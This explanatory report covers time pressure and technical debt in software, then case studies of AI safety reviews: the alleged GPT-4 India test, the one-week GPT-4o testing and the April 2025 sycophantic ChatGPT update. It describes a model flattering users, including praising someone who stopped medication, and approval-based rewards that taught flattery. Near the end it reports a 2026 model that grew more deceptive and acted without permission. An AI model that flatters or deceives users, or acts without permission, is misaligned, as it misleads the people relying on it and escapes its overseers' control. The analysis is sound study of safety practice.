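In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) reviewed 102 papers and compared the findings of those that had measured actual results, using company data or experiments. Seven papers found that time pressure made work more efficient, two that it helped only up to a point, and two that it made work less efficient. Nine papers found that time pressure lowered quality and three found that it improved it, though two of those three results could easily be due to chance.

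One of the studies that found no significant loss of quality was a controlled experiment by Mäntylä and others, in which 54 subjects wrote test cases or reviewed requirements. According to *Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025), the experiment produced 97 observations. Subjects under time pressure got more done per unit of time. Their test cases were about as good as those of subjects without time pressure. Reviewers under pressure found slightly fewer defects, but the difference was not statistically significant.

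In another experiment, Mäntylä and Juha Itkonen gave some software testers less time than others. The hurried testers each found fewer defects but more per hour. A company that combined the results of several hurried testers could find 71% more defects with the same total effort, though it would have to sort out the duplicates. Heikki Topi's team asked people to write database queries and found that time pressure reduced the number of correct answers without making anyone faster, apparently because the subjects could not speed up their thinking.

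The effect of time pressure on quality depends on the kind of work. At a telecom company that Kuutila and colleagues cite, time pressure was the root cause of 40% of all defects. It was the root cause of 70% of algorithm defects but only 17% of defects in which a function was missing or wrong.

Project records are similarly mixed. One company's projects with shortened schedules had no more defects than its other projects. But a study of teams spread across several locations found that expected defects were 47% higher at the highest level of time pressure than at the lowest. The study measured time pressure by how many tasks people had to do at once.

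Hurried work can look efficient in an experiment but inefficient over a whole project, because the experiment ends before anyone has to repair the errors. Most of the cost and simulation models in the review assume that a compressed schedule increases total effort, partly because of such repairs.

Time pressure also affects project decisions. In one experiment that Kuutila and colleagues describe, people under pressure were more willing to report bad news, an encouraging sign for catching safety problems before a launch. But managers may still ignore what they hear. Researchers who followed an internet start-up for 19 months saw managers create a sense of emergency to speed up decisions. This helped the company grow at first, but the managers later ignored valid objections because they cared more about deciding quickly than deciding well, and the company went bankrupt.

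Some evidence supports two remedies. In an experiment on buying software, people under time pressure searched for information best when they also had to explain their choice in writing. Teams could copy this at launch meetings by requiring a written reason for shipping each known problem. After every few weeks of development, a large software company set aside a period with no assigned tasks and no coding. Its teams kept to their schedules better afterwards. Unlike the slack in Austin's model, this time was not attached to any one task, so developers couldn't use it up by working more slowly.

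### Debt before a release

Programmers call postponed work technical debt when it lets them ship sooner but makes later changes take more work. Edbert and colleagues studied it across 371 releases of eight open-source projects with regular release dates. They used a program to estimate how many minutes it would take to fix the weaknesses in each day's last version of the code, then examined how fast that estimate grew between releases.

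In about half the projects, debt clearly built up faster as a release approached. In Home Assistant, which runs household devices and has monthly releases, this happened before 56% of releases. Jenkins, a tool with weekly releases, most often showed no change. Edbert and colleagues found no evidence of a causal link between deadlines and debt across the projects. Their measure also covers untidy code, which may never harm a user.

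Home Assistant's developers closed unusually many issues in the bug tracker just before 75% of the project's deadlines, and people opened unusually many just after 85% of those deadlines. Hurried work may have caused some of the new issues, but a release also puts new code in front of many more people, who find more faults in it.

### Debt in machine learning code

Developers sometimes admit to technical debt in code comments. A typical comment is "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3". A tokenizer splits text into pieces for a model. Researchers can search for such comments and see how long they stay in the code.

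*An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) compared 318 machine learning projects with 318 projects that did not use machine learning. The share of code comments admitting technical debt was twice as high in the median machine learning project as in the median project without it. More of the debt was in code for preparing data and building models than in code for checking or deploying models.

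*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) repeated the comparison and added projects built around large language models, with 159 projects in each group.

| | Language model projects | Other machine learning projects | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time before a project's first such comment | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
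| Median time a comment lasts | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Share of all such comments later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Share of files whose first such comment was later removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Machine learning projects now have only about 1.3 times as much technical debt admitted in code comments as ordinary software. More worryingly, developers remove about half of these comments, but almost never the first one in a file. Selvanayagam and colleagues think that later code comes to depend on the early compromise until it is too hard to change. If so, putting off a fix is riskier at the start of a project than near the end.

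The numbers are rough because a program picked out the comments. When the researchers checked 377 comments it had flagged in language model projects, 166 did not admit to any debt, so the true shares are probably lower. The comparison between groups is sound only if the program had a similar error rate in each.

In the language model projects, 30% of the debt was in deployment and monitoring and 23% was in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Only 8% was in evaluation and 4% in alignment, which here means the code for adjusting a model's behaviour. Selvanayagam and colleagues consider debt in those last two areas generally less critical. That seems doubtful for safety, because a team with an unfinished evaluation could miss a dangerous behaviour. The shares may also be low because these projects contain little evaluation or alignment code.

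*A First Look at the Lifecycle of DL-Specific Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Recupito, De Martino and colleagues, 2025) traced 185 comments in which developers acknowledged postponed work in 40 deep learning projects. The comments about training and hardware had lasted longest. The study included only comments still in the code, so it can't show how long such debt typically lasts. Developers had added 64 of the comments while building features and 55 while fixing bugs, so repairs can create postponed work too.

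### How long reported faults wait

Public bug trackers show what happens after someone reports a fault. Recent large studies cover scientific software, which, like AI code, depends on big datasets and many outside tools. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) examined 15,760 issues in software for analysing biological data. Developers had closed 79% of them. The median time to close was 28 days, but the mean was 131 days because some issues took far longer. Issues were more likely to be closed if people had discussed them, if someone was responsible for them and if the cause was clear. Requests for new features were more likely to stay open.

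*What Drives Issue Resolution Speed* (2025) found a median resolution time of 18 days across 21,166 issues in software that runs scientific workflows. Developers had closed 69% of the issues and ignored 11%. Projects with more issues tended to take longer to resolve each one.

These medians understate the wait because they leave out every issue that is still open. An AI company that reported its average time to fix a safety problem would understate the wait in the same way, and it could lower the average by fixing only the easy problems.

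*Hot Fixing Software* (2024), a review of research on urgent repairs, cites a study in which developers reacted relatively quickly to security bugs. It also cites evidence that projects with shorter release cycles fix bugs faster but fix a smaller share of them. Frequent releases may therefore shorten the wait only for the bugs a team chooses to fix.

People who discover security flaws can add pressure by setting a disclosure deadline, a date on which they will publish the details whether or not the company has a patch. In Austin's terms, this makes leaving the flaw alone worse for the company, since customers and attackers will soon know about it. The deadline can also encourage a hasty patch that leaves the underlying weakness in place. Deadlines work best when the company can produce a patch in time. Chrome's team, for example, aims to patch its worst vulnerabilities within 30 days.

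### Which findings apply to AI models

Austin's reasoning about careers applies to AI companies with little change, because a safety engineer who asks for a delay can look bad beside a colleague who doesn't. But the penalty for poor quality may be weaker. A shortcut that harms a few users may never damage the company's reputation, so the engineer may face few consequences. In the worked example, if Q1 falls from 3 to 1, Ana doesn't ask for more time until 90% of deadlines are unrealistic.

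The experiments on testing probably apply to red teaming, which also involves people searching for faults by hand. Several testers working briefly in parallel may be a good way to find jailbreaks before a launch. They would be less likely to find a harm that develops over weeks of conversation, because adding testers doesn't shorten the time it takes to develop.

Findings about fix times are the hardest to apply to AI models, because engineers may not be able to correct a model's bad behaviour by patching a line of code. They may have to collect new examples, retrain the model and then repeat the evaluations, because training that corrects one behaviour can alter others. If a company starts a training run every eight weeks, a fix that misses one run by a day has to wait nearly eight weeks for the next, however urgent it is.

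Companies can protect users within hours by restoring an older model, blocking certain outputs or changing the system prompt. But a filter or a new prompt adds technical debt, because the behaviour remains in the model and may reappear when someone words a request differently.

Studies of code comments would not detect that debt. Bhatia and colleagues studied only comments, not debt in training data or in the models themselves. A programmer who skips a test may leave a "TODO" comment in the code, but nobody can leave one in a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. The closest equivalent would be a list of the evaluations a model had failed when the company released it, with a date for fixing each failure.

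## Reviews cut short or skipped: GPT-4 in India and the GPT-4o launch

In two early cases, former and current OpenAI employees said that a product reached users without an adequate safety review. Microsoft allegedly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the approval of a joint safety board. Microsoft disputed this account. In May 2024, OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. OpenAI confirmed that the tests took a week but said that was long enough.

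### What the Deployment Safety Board was for

OpenAI trained the models and Microsoft put them into products such as Bing, so neither company could review a release properly on its own. In 2023, Microsoft told the British government how the two companies reviewed releases together. They had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one went to a joint Deployment Safety Board before its first release or its use in another product. Teams documented how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks, and included results from red teaming and outside evaluations where appropriate. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately, because it could add safeguards there. For example, it limited the number of exchanges in a Bing chatbot session to stop long conversations from drifting.

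According to Microsoft, the companies set up the board's process in 2021, before any law required one, and used it on several frontier models, including GPT-4.

Microsoft once withdrew a model because it had missed a safety review. In April 2024, its researchers in Beijing published an open model and took it down within hours, according to a report carried by Slashdot. They said they had "accidentally missed" the required safety testing. An employee explained that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve any model before publication. The withdrawal enforced that rule, but it could not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

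### The test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the India test in a June 2024 New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. He said that Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Colleagues had told him that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

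Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, replied that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Microsoft had been less specific in a 2023 statement to Semafor, which dated the first Indian trials of its chat feature to late 2020 and described the technology behind it only as "earlier models". That doesn't make clear which model Indian users were talking to two years later.

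Other accounts support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from a book about OpenAI by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on insiders. In Hagey's account, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors. Altman also told the directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. If this is right, the directors could not rely on the safety board as a check, because they didn't know what it had approved.

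The process that Microsoft described required a review before first release or use in a product, and a trial on the public counts as use in a product. There is a reasonable argument for running a small trial before the full review, because it can reveal problems that testers miss and reviewers can then consider them, but the people in the trial are also the first a dangerous model could harm.

### Campbell's testimony and the verdict

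The India test came up again in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns its competitor xAI, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning a charitable mission. His lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, most recently on a team that studied the risks of highly capable AI. In *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, Drecksler (2026) reports Campbell's testimony that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research to products. As an example, Campbell said that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it.

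On cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took enormous computing power, like that OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." The exchange was about OpenAI's reasons for becoming more commercial and did not address her account of India.

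Other parts of her testimony helped OpenAI. According to a Business Insider story that Sarkari Forms reposted as *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, Campbell said that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She had also signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return after the directors fired him in November 2023. She said she had feared that OpenAI would fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

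The India test could matter even if GPT-4 posed no great risk to its users. The two companies would need the same process for later, more capable models, and a team that skips a review without consequences has less reason to wait for the next review. The precedent would be worse if the safety board did learn of the test and took no action.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, reasoned similarly about another alleged lapse. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept this conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was a paid expert on nonprofit governance and had no evidence of his own about what Altman did.

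Tasha McCauley, a former director, made the allegation in a recorded deposition. She said Altman had wrongly claimed that the legal department had said the model could skip the review. Business Insider's story places this launch in India, but it seems to have merged two episodes, since GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, about a year after the test that Kokotajlo described.

On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, so it did not decide whether Microsoft had skipped the review in India, whether Altman had misled the directors, or whether OpenAI's safety practices were good enough. It deliberated for less than two hours after a three-week trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk, but neither side is unscathed* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The judge had made clear early on that she did not want the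 trial to become a debate about AI's dangers. Neither the verdict nor Campbell's testimony establishes whether OpenAI's reviews were sound.

### One week to test GPT-4o

The dispute over GPT-4o began with a Washington Post report in July 2024, which the Sun Journal republished. A year earlier, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. GPT-4o was the company's first major opportunity to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders.

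Testers ran the evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees. Before the testing started, OpenAI had invited staff to a party to celebrate the model. One of the three people said that the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe" and that "we basically failed at the process." The employees had expected the model to pass, but they objected that OpenAI had treated its new safety process as an afterthought.

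A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave the Post the most detailed account of how the week came about. In April, the team member told company leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, that time would be tight. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

Before it had the final model, the team also rehearsed the tests for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

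The fallback was a sensible precaution. A tester who found something alarming would not have had to ask for a delay, something earlier research suggests people avoid doing when they expect it to hurt their careers. But the fallback also protected the launch date, since the party could go ahead whichever version the tests led OpenAI to release in May. The plan depended on the Safety Advisory Group recognizing an alarming result in the short time it had.

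The representative said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed", and that the team said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Held also said that OpenAI had withheld some audio and visual features to continue its safety work and would allow more time for testing in future.

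The company and its critics therefore agree on most of the facts. They disagree about whether a complete set of tests is enough if staff have almost no time to repeat the tests or think about the results. Outsiders couldn't check either view. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the Post that there were "no meaningful assurances" that companies followed their own policies faithfully.

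### What a later lawsuit alleges

Lawyers suing OpenAI over harm to users have since made a stronger accusation about the same episode. Tech Justice Law's complaint *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, on behalf of a Californian man who attempted suicide in March 2025, alleges that GPT-4o had reinforced his delusions for weeks. The table compares the complaint's claims about the launch with what people told the Post.

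| Question | Employees quoted by the Post | OpenAI's reply in the Post | Lines's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long did testing take? | One week | One week, which was enough but "squeezed" | Months of testing cut to one week |
| Who decided? | Leaders set the launch date | Leaders and the preparedness team agreed on a fallback | Altman personally overruled the safety team |
| What did people expect of the model? | That it would pass | The Post gives no prediction from the company | OpenAI knew it was dangerous |
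| Did OpenAI follow its process? | It "basically failed" | It "didn't cut corners" | Altman deliberately got around safety protocols |

The complaint repeats the employee's remark about the party almost word for word, but the Post did not report that Altman had overruled anyone, or that the team had planned months of tests and then dropped most of them. These claims in the complaint are still allegations, and the employee's remark doesn't add support for them. The lawyers may obtain evidence as the case proceeds.

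The complaint also connects the rushed tests to a kind of harm they were not designed to find. OpenAI's preparedness tests were for catastrophes, which it defined as events that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. A chatbot that encourages one user's delusions falls outside that definition, so six months of the same tests would probably not have revealed the problem. By the complaint's own account, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in November 2024 and January 2025, so Lines was using a later version by the time of his crisis. A stronger criticism would be that OpenAI needed to run a different kind of test and repeat it after each update.

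### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, nine months after OpenAI said it would allow more time for safety testing, the Financial Times reported that the company had reduced it. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarized the report as saying that OpenAI now gave testers days instead of months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless" and said OpenAI should be growing more cautious.

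When a journalist asked about the story the following week, an OpenAI spokesperson referred to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

The drop from six months to a few days may not be a like-for-like comparison. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, while some later releases were smaller steps. A company can also give each tester less time without reducing the total amount of testing, by hiring more testers or automating their work.

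Still, 130 people can't do everything in a week that five can do in six months, which is long enough for a company to find a problem, retrain the model and test it again, perhaps several times. A week allows roughly one round of tests, so if a serious problem turns up late in the week, the company has to delay the launch, release something else or release the model with the flaw.

The public record does not show whether testers at OpenAI have been getting more days or fewer since then. OpenAI now runs some of its checks much earlier, so the time just before a launch is a poorer measure of how much testing a model gets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was delaying the release of its Astra model while it strengthened its security, but that delay may not have given testers more time with the model.

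### Whether more time would have changed a decision

If Held's account is right, OpenAI's shortened testing affected what it released in May 2024, because some features came later. Nobody has shown that a longer test would have stopped the release of the rest of GPT-4o. But even if the lost time only made OpenAI less confident in its decision, that still increased the risk.

Suppose, using invented figures, that five of every 100 new models have a serious flaw, that a company releases every model that passes its tests, and that the tests never raise a false alarm.

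| | Six-month test | One-week test | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of serious flaws caught | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Flawed models stopped, per 100 models | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Chance that a released model has a serious flaw | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5% |

The two tests lead to different decisions for only two models in 100, so someone looking back at a single launch will usually conclude that the shorter test made no difference. Yet a model that passes the shorter test is about five times as likely to have a serious flaw as one that passes the longer test. A company willing to accept a 1% risk should release a model that has passed the six-month test, but keep testing one that has only passed the one-week test. If it releases both, it has accepted a higher risk, even if nobody discussed it.

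A longer review might not have helped in India. If Kokotajlo's account is right, the safety board heard that Bing was behaving strangely while Microsoft was still testing it on a limited group, and let the wider release go ahead anyway.

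## The April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI began rolling out an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The update was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Experienced staff had tried it before the launch and felt that something was off, but OpenAI launched it because it had done well in evaluations and users in an A/B test liked it. The company began removing it on April 28.

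OpenAI explained the decision in its postmortem of May 2. That November, The New York Times published a second account, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the user data more weight than the testers' doubts, but the accounts differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem.

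### Good numbers and a bad feeling

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company narrowed them to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then tested those on some users. Staff called the winner HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also did a spot check. A team member told the Times that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

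OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, so the team had no number to weigh against the A/B results. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. In triage terms, a sycophancy test was in the "fix later" group, and the testers' complaint had no severity rating. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and a week later said that this had been the wrong decision.

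The decision to launch was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. People who have spent years shaping a chatbot's personality may object to any change in its tone, including changes that users like for good reason. OpenAI could also undo an update in about a day. A company that stopped a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little.

But OpenAI would have lost little by delaying briefly, since it expected the update to be fairly subtle. In a week, staff could have written a few hundred prompts containing bad ideas and counted how often HH and the existing version praised them. They could also have used an existing test. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists public datasets for testing sycophancy. An existing test might have missed some of the behaviour, because a model can correct a user's facts and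 still praise their plans excessively. Even so, the testers would have had a figure to present when OpenAI decided whether to launch.

Users noticed the flattery immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Some answers were more dangerous. Georgetown Law cites a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes someone pretending to have an eating disorder who asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and received them.

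By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring an earlier version. The flattery had been just as severe on Thursday, but OpenAI made it a priority only after users complained in public.

### How approval ratings could teach a model to flatter

OpenAI adjusts a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals score qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets.

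The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this could happen. A user plans to spend their savings on the soggy cereal café, and the model can reply candidly or flatter them. The primary signal scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Signals that reflect users' approval score the candid reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. Engineers want to make two changes, each of which would move 20% of the total weight from the primary signal to the approval signals.

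| Weight on users' approval | Score of candid reply | Score of flattering reply | Reply that training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (neither change) | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| 20% (either change alone) | 0.72 | 0.58 | Candid |
| 40% (both changes) | 0.64 | 0.66 | Flattering |

The result flips when approval has 37.5% of the weight. An engineer who tested either change alone would find that the model still preferred candour. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and it said that each change in the April update, which also involved memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial on its own. It called this explanation an early assessment and did not give the real weights.

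A thumbs-up also records only how someone feels about one answer at that moment. A user may give a thumbs-up to advice to quit their job, follow it, and regret it a month later. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI may have begun relying on users' approval well before the April 2025 update. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), an article in The Wall Street Journal, describes how the company trained GPT-4o. In passages that the blogger ziyunli quotes in a post of the same title, people involved in the training describe a method called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. Prerelease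 versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but the model was popular with users. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. OpenAI did not mention those warnings in its postmortem.

Training on approval also made the A/B test a weaker check. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are helpful. The testers' opinions came from a separate source, which was a good reason to take them more seriously.

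A later experiment suggests that ordinary users would have had trouble spotting the problem for OpenAI. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"; Lee, 2026) summarizes a Stanford study of 2,405 people, published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize or make up with someone. Yet they also trusted that model more and were more eager to use it again, so it would have looked like the better product in an A/B test.

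Serious harm is also too rare to show up in an A/B test's averages. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 70 people in a test of 100,000.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

The table compares OpenAI's postmortem with what employees told the Times.

| Question | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
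|---|---|---|
| What did testers object to? | Some were concerned about tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off | HH was too eager to keep talking and to validate the user |
| Had testers identified sycophancy? | They had not explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, though staff had discussed the risk "for a while" | The Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss it |
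| What did the A/B test show? | Users seemed to like the model | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily |
| What did OpenAI restore? | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" | GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic |

The accounts of the A/B test are compatible. OpenAI says it measures "usage patterns", among other things, but it did not say that a rise in daily visits had counted in the update's favour. This omission makes the decision look more like a judgement about what users enjoyed and less like one about growth. The Times reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

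The accounts of what the testers said are harder to reconcile. Both could be true if the testers raised sycophancy on Slack but did not include it in their formal test results. The Slack discussion could also be one of the earlier ones that OpenAI acknowledged. "Over-the-top language" is a complaint about tone and style, so the two accounts may describe the same remarks.

The two accounts still imply different mistakes. In OpenAI's version, the company failed to investigate a vague feeling, while in the employees' version, the team responsible for the chatbot's personality had identified the problem and the company launched anyway. The Times mentions the Slack channel before the launch decision but doesn't say when the channel was created. If the channel came before that decision, OpenAI's statement that nobody had "explicitly flagged" sycophancy is true only in a narrow, procedural sense.

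Dated messages from the channel would settle much of this, especially if they showed whether the people who approved the launch had read them. Neither account identifies those people. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who was accountable for authorizing the release.

Three employees told the Times about the channel, which is stronger evidence than a single anonymous source. But they spoke after the scandal and may have remembered the warnings as clearer than they were. OpenAI had an interest in saying that nobody had identified the problem, but it also volunteered that it had overruled its own experts. Because that admission was embarrassing, it makes the rest of OpenAI's account more credible.

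### The March version and the safer GPT-5

OpenAI went back to GG, which was "more balanced" than HH but still flattered users. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG. GG was better at maths, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains, so it fixed the worst of the flattery at once and left the rest for later.

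OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in use. The company acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next main model, that a system prompt affects a model's answers less than further training does.

There had been signs of harm before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide that month and died in April. His parents have sued OpenAI.

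The Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases span a much longer period than the few days HH was live, and the count does not show how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

Some staff had foreseen this kind of harm years earlier. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Colleagues argued at the time that adults should be free to use AI companions.

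OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. In a test on a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. The early results from real use are more persuasive, because a model should do better on a test of something it was trained to avoid. In those early results, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

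Outside experts also thought GPT-5 was safer. Stanford psychiatrists working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October, OpenAI updated the model after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of what the company wanted, and introduces evaluations that include one for emotional reliance.

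GPT-4o remained available until February 13, 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) noted that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. The company had meant to retire it when GPT-5 came out. Some users had found GPT-5 cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend.

### Code Orange

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

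Hill and Valentino-DeVries also quote an OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, who said that the company pays attention to whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." That is often true, since someone who gets good help with a tax form will probably come back for the next one. A target for daily users also doesn't reward long sessions, because a person who asks one question counts the same as one who talks all night.

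But a count of daily users can't distinguish usefulness from dependence. OpenAI had reason to worry about this, because its month-long study of 981 people with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since people who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more. Still, HH had brought users back more often, and a team told to raise daily use has a reason to choose a similar version again, unless a separate test can stop the launch. The memo is evidence of that pressure, but not evidence that anyone lowered a safety standard to meet the goal.

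The pressure continued in December, when Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on users' feedback and could now benefit from such training. One person who had worked on GPT-4o said this kind of training had given daily use "a 'wow' bump". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT nevertheless missed a separate target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

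### Did OpenAI keep its promise in 2026?

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B test results looked good. It also said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, give spot checks more weight and sometimes add a trial for volunteers.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed the postmortem and compared it to a good report on a service outage. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the spot checks. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, objected in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that OpenAI would now test for sycophancy but tended to test only for particular problems. He wanted a test for every behaviour in the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave) that a model might plausibly get wrong. The Model Spec already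 included an instruction against sycophancy when HH came out.

The best evidence that OpenAI kept its promise is its decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to act without permission. Before the promise, OpenAI had mostly just tracked deception.

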